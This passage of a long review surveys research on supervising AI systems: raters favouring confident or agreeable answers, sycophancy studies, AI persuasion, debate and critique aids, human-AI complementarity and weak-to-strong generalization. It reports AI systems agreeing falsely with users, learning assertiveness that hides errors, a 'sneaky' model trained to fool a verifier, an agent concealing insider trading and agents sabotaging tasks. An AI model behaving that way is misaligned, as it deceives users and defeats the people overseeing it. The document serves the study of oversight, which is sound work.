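The raters ranked the styles by number of errors in exactly the reverse order of the researchers. They found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the differences they found between styles may be partly chance. But chance can't explain why raters reported about a tenth as many errors as the researchers in authoritative answers and more than half as many in unsure ones.

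These raters probably had too little time to check the answers properly. They were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they earned £0.60 for each pair of answers and typically made more than £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes searching two answers for seven kinds of error. Someone in a hurry has to rely on impressions, so a confident tone makes an answer seem better.

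Hosking and colleagues suggest that using trained raters, or carefully combining several raters' judgements, could reduce the problem. Training might well help, but a majority vote would not, because the raters tended to make the same mistake.

Ratings of overall quality are even less sensitive to factual errors. In another of their experiments, some people marked errors and others scored the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors had much less effect. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, so a learner trained on such scores could gain by sounding more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of this in Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF and sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. But the models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that training had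 begun to mislead people.

### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward a model for agreeing with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Suggesting a wrong answer could lower an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%, even when the user said they were very unsure.

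To find out whether human feedback was responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

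Small preferences can become important when a learner trains on them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the reward model behind Claude 2, selecting answers that it scored highly or training a model to produce them. Some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When the researchers added an explicit request for the truth to the conversation, selecting answers with the same reward model gave more truthful results. So the model's scores could reflect truthfulness to some extent, but without the request they didn't give it enough weight.

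They also report that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake over one that corrected it. This is weaker evidence about training because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the model that wrote those answers was instructed to deceive.

Agreement is often the right response, though, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated appropriate from inappropriate agreement by using a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. On a set of examples, the model's judgements of whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

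| | Anthropic's dataset | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in many comparisons the two answers were equally agreeable. Much of the preference comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters teach models to flatter. Even so, a reward model trained on many of users' valid claims could learn to reward agreement in general, including when the user is wrong.

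The datasets differed in how strongly raters preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. The preference was by far the strongest in Chatbot Arena, where users judged replies to their own messages. Anthropic's raters had to imagine that they had written the messages. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values, and its raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers to such claims. It makes sense that people find it hardest to reward a reply that corrects them, but the datasets also contain different conversations, so the raters' role may not be the whole explanation.

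A user who doesn't know that a claim is wrong is outmatched on that claim, however long they spend on it. A user who knows it is wrong but chooses to reward it because they enjoy the agreement is not overwhelmed in any of the three senses, though the learner will still learn to agree with them.

### Persuasion by AI and by human experts

In all these studies, any persuasion by the model was a by-product. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues instead told several leading models to change people's minds. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a person, and rated their agreement again. They weren't told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

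Compared with the control group, the AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the policy. Randomly chosen members of the public moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and elite competitive debaters 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the policies, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, an AI and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised average donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by just under 7 pence.

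Speed and length seem to explain most of the difference. A typical AI message had 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, it was as persuasive as debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, those that made more claims changed people's minds more.

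Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard a higher share of inaccurate ones were hardly any more likely to think that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). On this evidence, the AI could say far more than its listeners could check. It lost its advantage over the experts when it had to say less.

Persuading someone is different from getting a wrong answer past a careful grader. Most of these policies have no agreed right answer, so a person whose opinion moves 13 points may not have made a mistake. The listeners heard only one side, weren't paid to find errors, and couldn't be expected to look up each claim. Wen and colleagues' judges earned more for correct verdicts and could test a program before approving it, though many still approved bad ones.

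When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to correct a reward model, which is trained on the rater's verdict at the time and not on any later doubts.

A grader can also insist on conditions that a listener in conversation rarely gets. If checking one claim takes two minutes, checking 37 takes 74 minutes and checking 12 takes 24. A grader who doesn't have time to check 37 claims can ask for shorter answers, or refuse to give credit for claims that nobody has checked.

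## Experiments with people judging with help from AI

A grader without time to check 37 claims could ask an AI to look them up and list the doubtful ones. Recursive reward modelling and debate both rely on this kind of help. But the AI makes mistakes too, and if it resembles the learner, it may miss what the learner got wrong. Its help can therefore make supervisors more accurate overall but worse at catching the learner's mistakes, so experiments need to measure both.

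### Scoring non-experts against experts

Ajeya Cotra proposed the sandwiching design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues illustrate it with her example of medical advice. People with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or reading the medical literature. They might ask the model each question in several ways and accept only answers that stay the same. Once they are satisfied, doctors review the advice. If it is poor, the researchers revise the method and start again, until they have one that works on the first attempt. Future supervisors would need such a method because no experts could tell them they had failed.

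Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler version in 2022. Participants could question an AI assistant but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. Five people answered exam questions on school, university and professional subjects. Another five had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. With the assistant's help, participants scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

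These figures leave out one person from each group who did very well unaided. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% and the other four scored 57%. Leaving these people out fits the design, because someone who beats the model isn't outmatched by it. But four people per task are too few to settle how much the assistant helps. In the story task, participants were limited more by time than by ability. Nobody trained a learner on the participants' answers, so no learner had a chance to find weaknesses in how people judge with an assistant.

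Sandwiching also stops working once no expert is good enough to check the result. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments he had worked on at OpenAI, Leike (2024) suggested deliberately planting flaws in answers instead. An answer with an added mistake is probably worse than the original, even if nobody knows how good the original was, so researchers can measure how often a supervisor prefers the original. Leike warned that it is hard to plant flaws that resemble the ones models produce on their own.

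### Critiques of summaries and code

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested one of the simplest kinds of help, a model that points out what is wrong with an answer. The models learned from critiques that people had written of short summaries. For example, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who searched alone. When someone had written a summary to mislead, people with critiques found the planted flaw 50% more often.

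Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. This suggests that an assistant can improve along with the learner. But the models could also recognise some answers as flawed without being able to name the flaw, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap between recognising and naming flaws closed as models grew. A supervisor who sees only critiques would miss any problem the model recognised but did not describe.

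OpenAI then trained CriticGPT to critique computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described them, and OpenAI used RLHF to train the critic to point them out. After this training, the critic missed far fewer inserted bugs. Leike estimated that a bigger model would have needed about 30 times as much computing in its initial training to achieve the same improvement. But the test used the same kind of inserted bugs as the training.

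In the more important test, people judged whether programs written by a model were correct, with and without the critic's help. They could not run the programs or write tests. Their average accuracy was higher with the critic, but the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". He hoped that a stronger critic would have a clearer effect.

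False alarms may be part of the problem. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, note that a critic that reports more real problems also tends to report more false ones. Suppose that 20% of programs have a bug, and that a critic flags 90% of those and 30% of the correct ones. Out of every 100 programs, a supervisor who believed every flag would reject 18 with a bug and 24 that were correct. Jain and colleagues add that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better overall than CriticGPT alone.

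### Solutions written for a checker

Another approach is to train the learner to write answers that are easier to judge. Leike described an experiment at OpenAI that used school mathematics problems. An "honest" model earned reward for solving a problem correctly and convincing a small verifier model, while a "sneaky" model earned reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong solution. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

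The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Over successive rounds of this training, people became more accurate and took less time. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people became less accurate at judging its solutions as training went on. Ordinary training can therefore make a model more accurate while making its solutions harder to check.

Training the model to write solutions that were easy to check made it solve far fewer problems than it could have. Leike thought this was because it had to do all its reasoning in the text that the verifier read. He suggested letting a model reason in private before writing a clear solution, but his team had not tried it. The method also needs problems with known answers during training. The problems in this experiment were hard for people only because of the time limit, so it doesn't show that people could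 judge work beyond their understanding.

### Debates before human judges

Debate gives the judge two critics with opposite goals. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues asked human judges to answer questions about stories they could not read. Two human debaters who had the text argued for different answers and could quote short passages. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard only one adviser, who argued for a wrong answer half the time.

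In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate the answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read in full. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate. This is some of the best evidence that an outmatched supervisor can benefit from AI help.

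But the judges in both experiments could understand the text and only lacked access to it, so a good quotation could supply what they were missing. Jain and colleagues conclude from the research so far that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. A supervisor who has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning may gain much less from debate.

Having the two sides respond to each other may also matter. Jain and colleagues tested a simpler display for fact-checking, which showed an AI-written argument that a sentence was accurate beside another that it was inaccurate. Neither argument responded to the other. People did no better with this display than with no help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored the display.

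### Sending the difficult cases to people

An AI can judge the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people, instead of helping them with every case. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They had an AI with web search rate each sentence as accurate or inaccurate 50 times, and used the share of ratings that agreed as its confidence.

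The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority vote of several human raters was correct on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people produced a net gain of about 30 correct judgments and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. Although people were less accurate overall, they improved the result because they made mistakes on different sentences than the AI did.

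The next experiments tested whether the AI could also help people with those 280 sentences. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of its work, such as the search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Raters who saw both reasoning and verdicts scored 84% to 86% when the AI was right, up from 71.3% without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, which roughly cancelled out the gains.

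Of the kinds of help tested, only search results with selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, raised overall accuracy significantly. When the AI was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the AI was wrong, raters were no less accurate with it (64.0%) than without help (61.5%). A person who sees only the evidence can still judge correctly when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

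With this help and a majority vote, accuracy on the whole set reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, since the ratings with help came later and people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a final round, unaided raters had improved a lot, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing these practised raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers would therefore have to keep testing whether the help they provide still works for their current raters.

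*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains on a wider range of questions, which covered expert knowledge, web searches, long stories and the detection of deception. Choosing between people's answers and the AI's based on their confidence scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

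Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to some of the questions it was least sure about. The people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the others. Most of the benefit came from people accepting the AI's correct answers, which the researchers could have used without asking anyone.

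In a second method, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people about those it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about stories but did not improve the detection of deception. Xu and colleagues think the smaller questions focused on what a conversation was about and not on whether the AI in it was behaving deceptively.

### How often people could correct an AI on safety tasks

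The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight datasets, most of which resemble work that supervisors of AI might do. In some, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether an AI agent had secretly sabotaged its task or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. In others, they checked facts or predicted which of two replies a user had preferred.

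Three people answered each question without help, three others with one kind of help, and three more with another. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's. Shi and colleagues compared the groups with two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They define the *opportunity* as the share of questions that people get right and the AI gets wrong, because choosing the human answer would correct a mistake. The *risk* is the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. The table compares unaided people with Sonnet.

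| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone scored 65.3% and people alone 62.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right unless both were wrong, which gives

$$65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

More generally, a perfect chooser beats the better of the two judges by the smaller of the opportunity, Ω, and the risk, *R*. People added more than a second AI did. On the questions Shi and colleagues held out for testing, a perfect chooser would score 74.9% with Sonnet and Gemini, but 79.1% with Sonnet and people.

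Some of the opportunity comes from lucky guesses, though. If a question has two possible answers and the AI picks the wrong one, a random guess will be right half the time, and a perfect chooser would pick the guess whenever it was right. Unaided people were right on only 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, although some of those had more than two possible answers. A chooser who doesn't already know the answers should therefore expect to score well below 78.0%.

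The questions are also unrepresentative of everyday supervision. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70% in a trial, since an almost perfect judge leaves little to correct. They rejected several tests of AI monitoring because models already scored 95% or more on them. On such tests, people could correct at most 5% of the model's answers, although those few mistakes could still be serious.

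### What help did to people's corrections

In one kind of help, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then combined the answers into a final one for the person to review.

| | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
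|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| On questions the AI got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| On questions the AI got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

The small changes in the first row are the net result of much larger gains and losses. With Sonnet's candidates, people scored 7.3 points higher on the 65.3% of questions that Sonnet got right, which raised their overall score by 4.8 points. They scored 16.1 points lower on the other 34.7%, which lowered it by 5.6. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so even a perfect chooser would score 72.4% instead of 78.0%.

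When people copy the AI's mistakes, their approval is no longer an independent check, and a learner trained on their judgements would be rewarded for the mistakes the AI overlooks. On instructions that a household robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with smaller questions.

In one example, a trading agent bought shares after receiving several insider tips. It told its manager that the tips had contributed to its decision, so the dataset labels the message not deceptive. All three unaided raters also judged it not deceptive. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, although none was more than 50% confident. One of the candidates contained an argument that the agent was trying to hide the basis for the trade.

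Raters who saw candidate answers were often shown the right one. When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset that included this example. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so the reasons it gave probably influenced them more than any deference to that ranking.

Splitting questions into smaller ones caused other problems. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers to the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work. On a question about a Danish film director, Gemini's own final answer was right, but each of the three raters started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in and reached a different wrong name. One of them had seen the right name in the first round but convinced themselves it was wrong in the second.

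### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues describe the comparisons between conditions as observational, because they collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning people at random. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people judged the household robot without help, while 43 judged it with smaller questions. If the unaided raters were more careful, part of the difference would come from that rather than from the help.

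The assistants also could not search the web on the fact-checking dataset, whereas the AI models in the comparison could. People's accuracy on that dataset fell by 26.3 points with candidate answers, and it might have fallen much less if the assistant had been able to search. On questions about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

Data processing can also create or hide an effect. On the cultural questions, the researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers people gave with the help of smaller questions, because the interface restricted what they could type. This difference produced most of the apparent benefit of help on that dataset until the researchers corrected it. They have not released the ratings, so nobody else can look for similar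 errors.

Still, two different kinds of help had the same effect, which resembles what Jain and colleagues found when they showed raters an AI's verdict along with its reasoning. In that experiment, all the groups worked during the same period. The results are strong enough to conclude that an AI's advice can make a supervisor's judgments worse, though quotations without a verdict did no harm.

Shi and colleagues suggest building on that result, or asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. Either method would need testing on questions that the AI gets wrong with high confidence. The earlier experiment used 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about, so it can't show whether people with help would catch the AI's confident mistakes.

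### Automatic choosers

Even useful human corrections have no effect unless a rule selects them over the AI's answers. Shi and colleagues tested simple rules, such as taking the more confident answer or consulting people when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold, on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the two judges alone. With all the test questions pooled, the best rule for Sonnet and unaided people scored 68.0%, one point more than Sonnet alone and 11 points less than a perfect chooser would score.

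The confidence measures did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Between a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, Sonnet's reported confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time. For agreement among the three human raters, the figure was 64%. Under one threshold rule, people paired with Gemini were consulted on only 54 of 3,163 test questions.

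On instructions that the household robot should have refused, people were right and all five of Sonnet's answers were wrong in 39 cases. A supervisor most needs people for mistakes like these, but Sonnet's confidence gave no reason to consult them. Its five answers agreed completely, so one of the rules kept its answer in every case.

Shi and colleagues also asked a language model to read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it. The model followed written guidance based on the results of Xu and colleagues, such as sending questions about social manipulation to people and questions about technical sabotage to AI. On average, this method did no better than always using the AI. Developers may therefore have to work out separately for each kind of task when to consult people.

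### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All these supervisors tried to answer whole questions. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that no single person can answer. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be certain that it isn't heart disease. Yin and colleagues show that, with enough statements of this kind, people can measure an AI's accuracy even if none of them could have answered the questions alone.

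Suppose each question has four possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer is in their field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the correct answer, and if not, they can rule out one of the three wrong ones. Because the choice is random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out.

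An AI that gives the right answer always avoids the one that the specialist ruled out. An AI that gives a wrong answer avoids it two times in three. The share of questions on which the AI avoids the ruled-out answer is therefore too generous as a score, but it can be corrected. If that share is *q* and there are *K* possible answers, the estimate of the AI's accuracy is

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

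With four possible answers, an AI that avoids the specialist's ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. Yin and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average if the specialists make no mistakes.

Each "no" carries little information. If four answers are equally likely, ruling one out supplies 0.42 bits, while naming the right one supplies 2. To estimate the accuracy *A* as precisely as one full answer does, the researchers need

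$$1 + \frac{K-2}{A}$$

answers of "no". That comes to 3.5 for an AI that is right 80% of the time on questions with four options. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it rises to 71. The method works best when there are few fields and the AI is already fairly good.

In a test on medical abstracts, the estimate of an AI's accuracy was 70.4% from full answers and 68.8% from answers of "no". Another test asked an AI to sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On a small set of reports, its estimated accuracy was 19% from full answers and 11% from answers of "no", but the second estimate had a margin of error too wide to be useful. With several times as many reports, the estimates were 22% and 27%. Combining both kinds of answer gave steadier estimates than using either alone.

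Yin and colleagues also used these scores, in place of true accuracy, to guide two programs that search for better ways to organise a language model's work, such as having it draft an answer and then criticise it. The resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics problems and medical abstracts. A signal that carried little information and was only ever negative was therefore enough to choose among designs, which is evidence against the view that each signal must be highly informative.

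The researchers used no real specialists in these tests. They generated every "yes" and "no" from answer keys, which in effect simulated perfect specialists. If each specialist instead failed to recognise one in ten cases from their own field, some of the AI's correct answers would count as ruled out. An AI that answers 70% of four-option questions correctly would then score about 64%, if its mistakes are unrelated to the specialists' mistakes. A learner trained on such scores would lose reward for recognising cases that the specialists miss.

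Each specialist therefore has to be a reliable judge of one field, though none has to match the AI in every field. The questions must also come with a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can be turned into questions of this kind. When an online service fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each part can say whether the fault is in their part. It's much harder to see what the list would be for a novel or a research plan.

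## Experiments with weaker models in the supervisor's place

Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a learner far more capable than they are at everything, because no such learner exists. Researchers can instead have a weak language model stand in for people and supervise a much stronger one. They can choose how far apart the two models are in ability and repeat the experiment cheaply.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

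In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), researchers at OpenAI set out the standard design. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it answer new questions. They then trained a large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, which gives a rough ceiling on what it could do. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

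$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student trained on the supervisor's answers scores 75%. The student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes. Because the measure is relative, a student can have a good PGR and still perform poorly. The student in this example still gets a quarter of the questions wrong.

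Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the gap was small, but almost nothing from the weakest supervisors. When students predicted which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, as a reward model does, they usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably work poorly for models more capable than people.

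Burns and colleagues explain the successes by what the student learned before the supervisor trained it. A model trained on a great deal of text may already be able to tell whether a film review is favourable, so the supervisor's answers only have to indicate that this is the task. If so, the student should sometimes keep its own answer when the supervisor's is different. The researchers added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's answers. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly harmed small students, which had learned less beforehand.

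Other remedies helped on particular tasks. In chess, results improved when the weak model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised a larger one, and so on up to the largest. The same procedure did not improve reward modelling. Training the student on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without any preferences, raised its PGR on reward modelling by 10 to 20 percentage points, but most of the gap remained.

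### When a student outgrows its supervisor's mistakes

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, and ordinary training on unlimited data should produce such a student. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this copying in reward modelling. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the end of its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, and by 15 on language questions. But finding that moment requires correct answers, which a real supervisor of a more capable learner wouldn't have.

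Whether the student copies the supervisor's mistakes depends partly on how they are distributed. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) shows that a student can correct a wrongly labelled example if many of the examples it treats as similar are labelled correctly. This removes random mistakes, but not mistakes that similar examples share. If 20% of the labels were wrong at random and the student in effect followed the majority in groups of nine similar examples, its error rate would be about 2%.

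*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) identifies overlapping examples, which can be solved in two ways, as another source of a strong model's advantage over its weak supervisor. For example, a weak model might recognise a bad review only by words such as "terrible", while a stronger model can also detect sarcasm. The weak model correctly labels sarcastic reviews that contain the word "terrible", and the strong model can learn from them that sarcasm goes with bad reviews. It can then classify sarcastic reviews that the weak model gets wrong.

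*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also finds that the supervisor must do well on new examples and have a realistic level of confidence, and that the student must not train on the supervisor's answers for too long. For one class of problems, it proves that under certain assumptions the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree.

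This theory gives less reason for optimism about human supervisors than the results on language questions might. Hosking and colleagues found that raters overlook factual errors in confident answers. Such raters get a whole group of similar examples wrong, in a consistent pattern that the student could easily learn.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better weak-to-strong methods. Each copy started from a vague suggestion, ran its own experiments and shared its findings with the others. A server returned the PGR of any predictions the agents submitted. The supervisor and student were both small, with half a billion and four billion parameters respectively. Their main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers was preferred.

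Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is somewhat tilted in the agents' favor, because they were free to invent methods while the people tuned existing ones, and because the two people spent only 112 hours in total if they worked eight hours a day. Still, the difference is too large to dismiss, and it came on a type of task where Burns and colleagues had recovered very little of the performance gap.

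Many of the methods relied heavily on the student's own knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.78, prompted the untrained student to pick the better answer, using several wordings and both answer orders. It estimated where the supervisor's labels were likely to be wrong, calculated the probability that each label was right, and trained the student on those probabilities. Another, with a PGR of 0.93, favoured versions of the student that confidently preferred the same answer whichever came first.

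Such methods are limited by the student's knowledge. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method, without any redesign, reached 0.94 on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The second method the researchers transferred reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse, because it depended on the student's untrained judgements, which were much poorer for code.

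The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. Anthropic describes the method as the most effective one, but according to the full account it was the one that had scored 0.78. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out Sonnet 4's knowledge because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two answers. Nobody has yet shown that the methods work on large models, though one failed trial doesn't rule that out.

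The high scores also depended on correct answers. The server used them to calculate each PGR, so the agents always had a measure of which ideas had worked. People supervising a learner on questions they can't answer would have no such score.

### Weak models as judges of debates

A weak model can also judge arguments between stronger ones. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine datasets. The judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In an alternative called consultancy, the judge could question a single model that argued for an answer, which was wrong half the time.

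Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because half of the advice is deliberately wrong. A more useful comparison is between judges who see a debate and judges who answer the question alone.

| Judge | Questions about a text the judge could not see | Other questions without images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No improvement | Worse |
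| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate mainly helped judges who lacked information, which agrees with Jain and colleagues' conclusion about human judges. Even then, every judge did better reading the text than hearing a debate about it. Judges who instead lacked ability benefited little or not at all, and the weakest judge gained nothing on either type of question.

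The researchers examined 12 logic problems that the strongest judge had decided wrongly after a debate. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. So a competent critic is not always enough, because the judge must also understand the criticism.

Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the stronger model argued for its own answer, which was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. Without an opponent, the model was about as convincing to judges when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, judges rejected far more of its wrong answers, but also some of its right ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy. Most chatbot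 users therefore lack the opposing model that made the judges more sceptical.

Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, which is mildly encouraging for debate. Holding three rounds of debate instead of one made no significant difference. The judges' earlier training may have put debate at a disadvantage, since it had prepared them to answer questions directly rather than weigh two sides. Nobody trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts, so the experiment could not test the prediction from the theory of debate that such training rewards honesty.

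### How success changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chance of success falls as the other model becomes more capable. They used Elo ratings, which express the difference between two chess players as a number of points. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and its opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

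$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time, one 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9% of the time.

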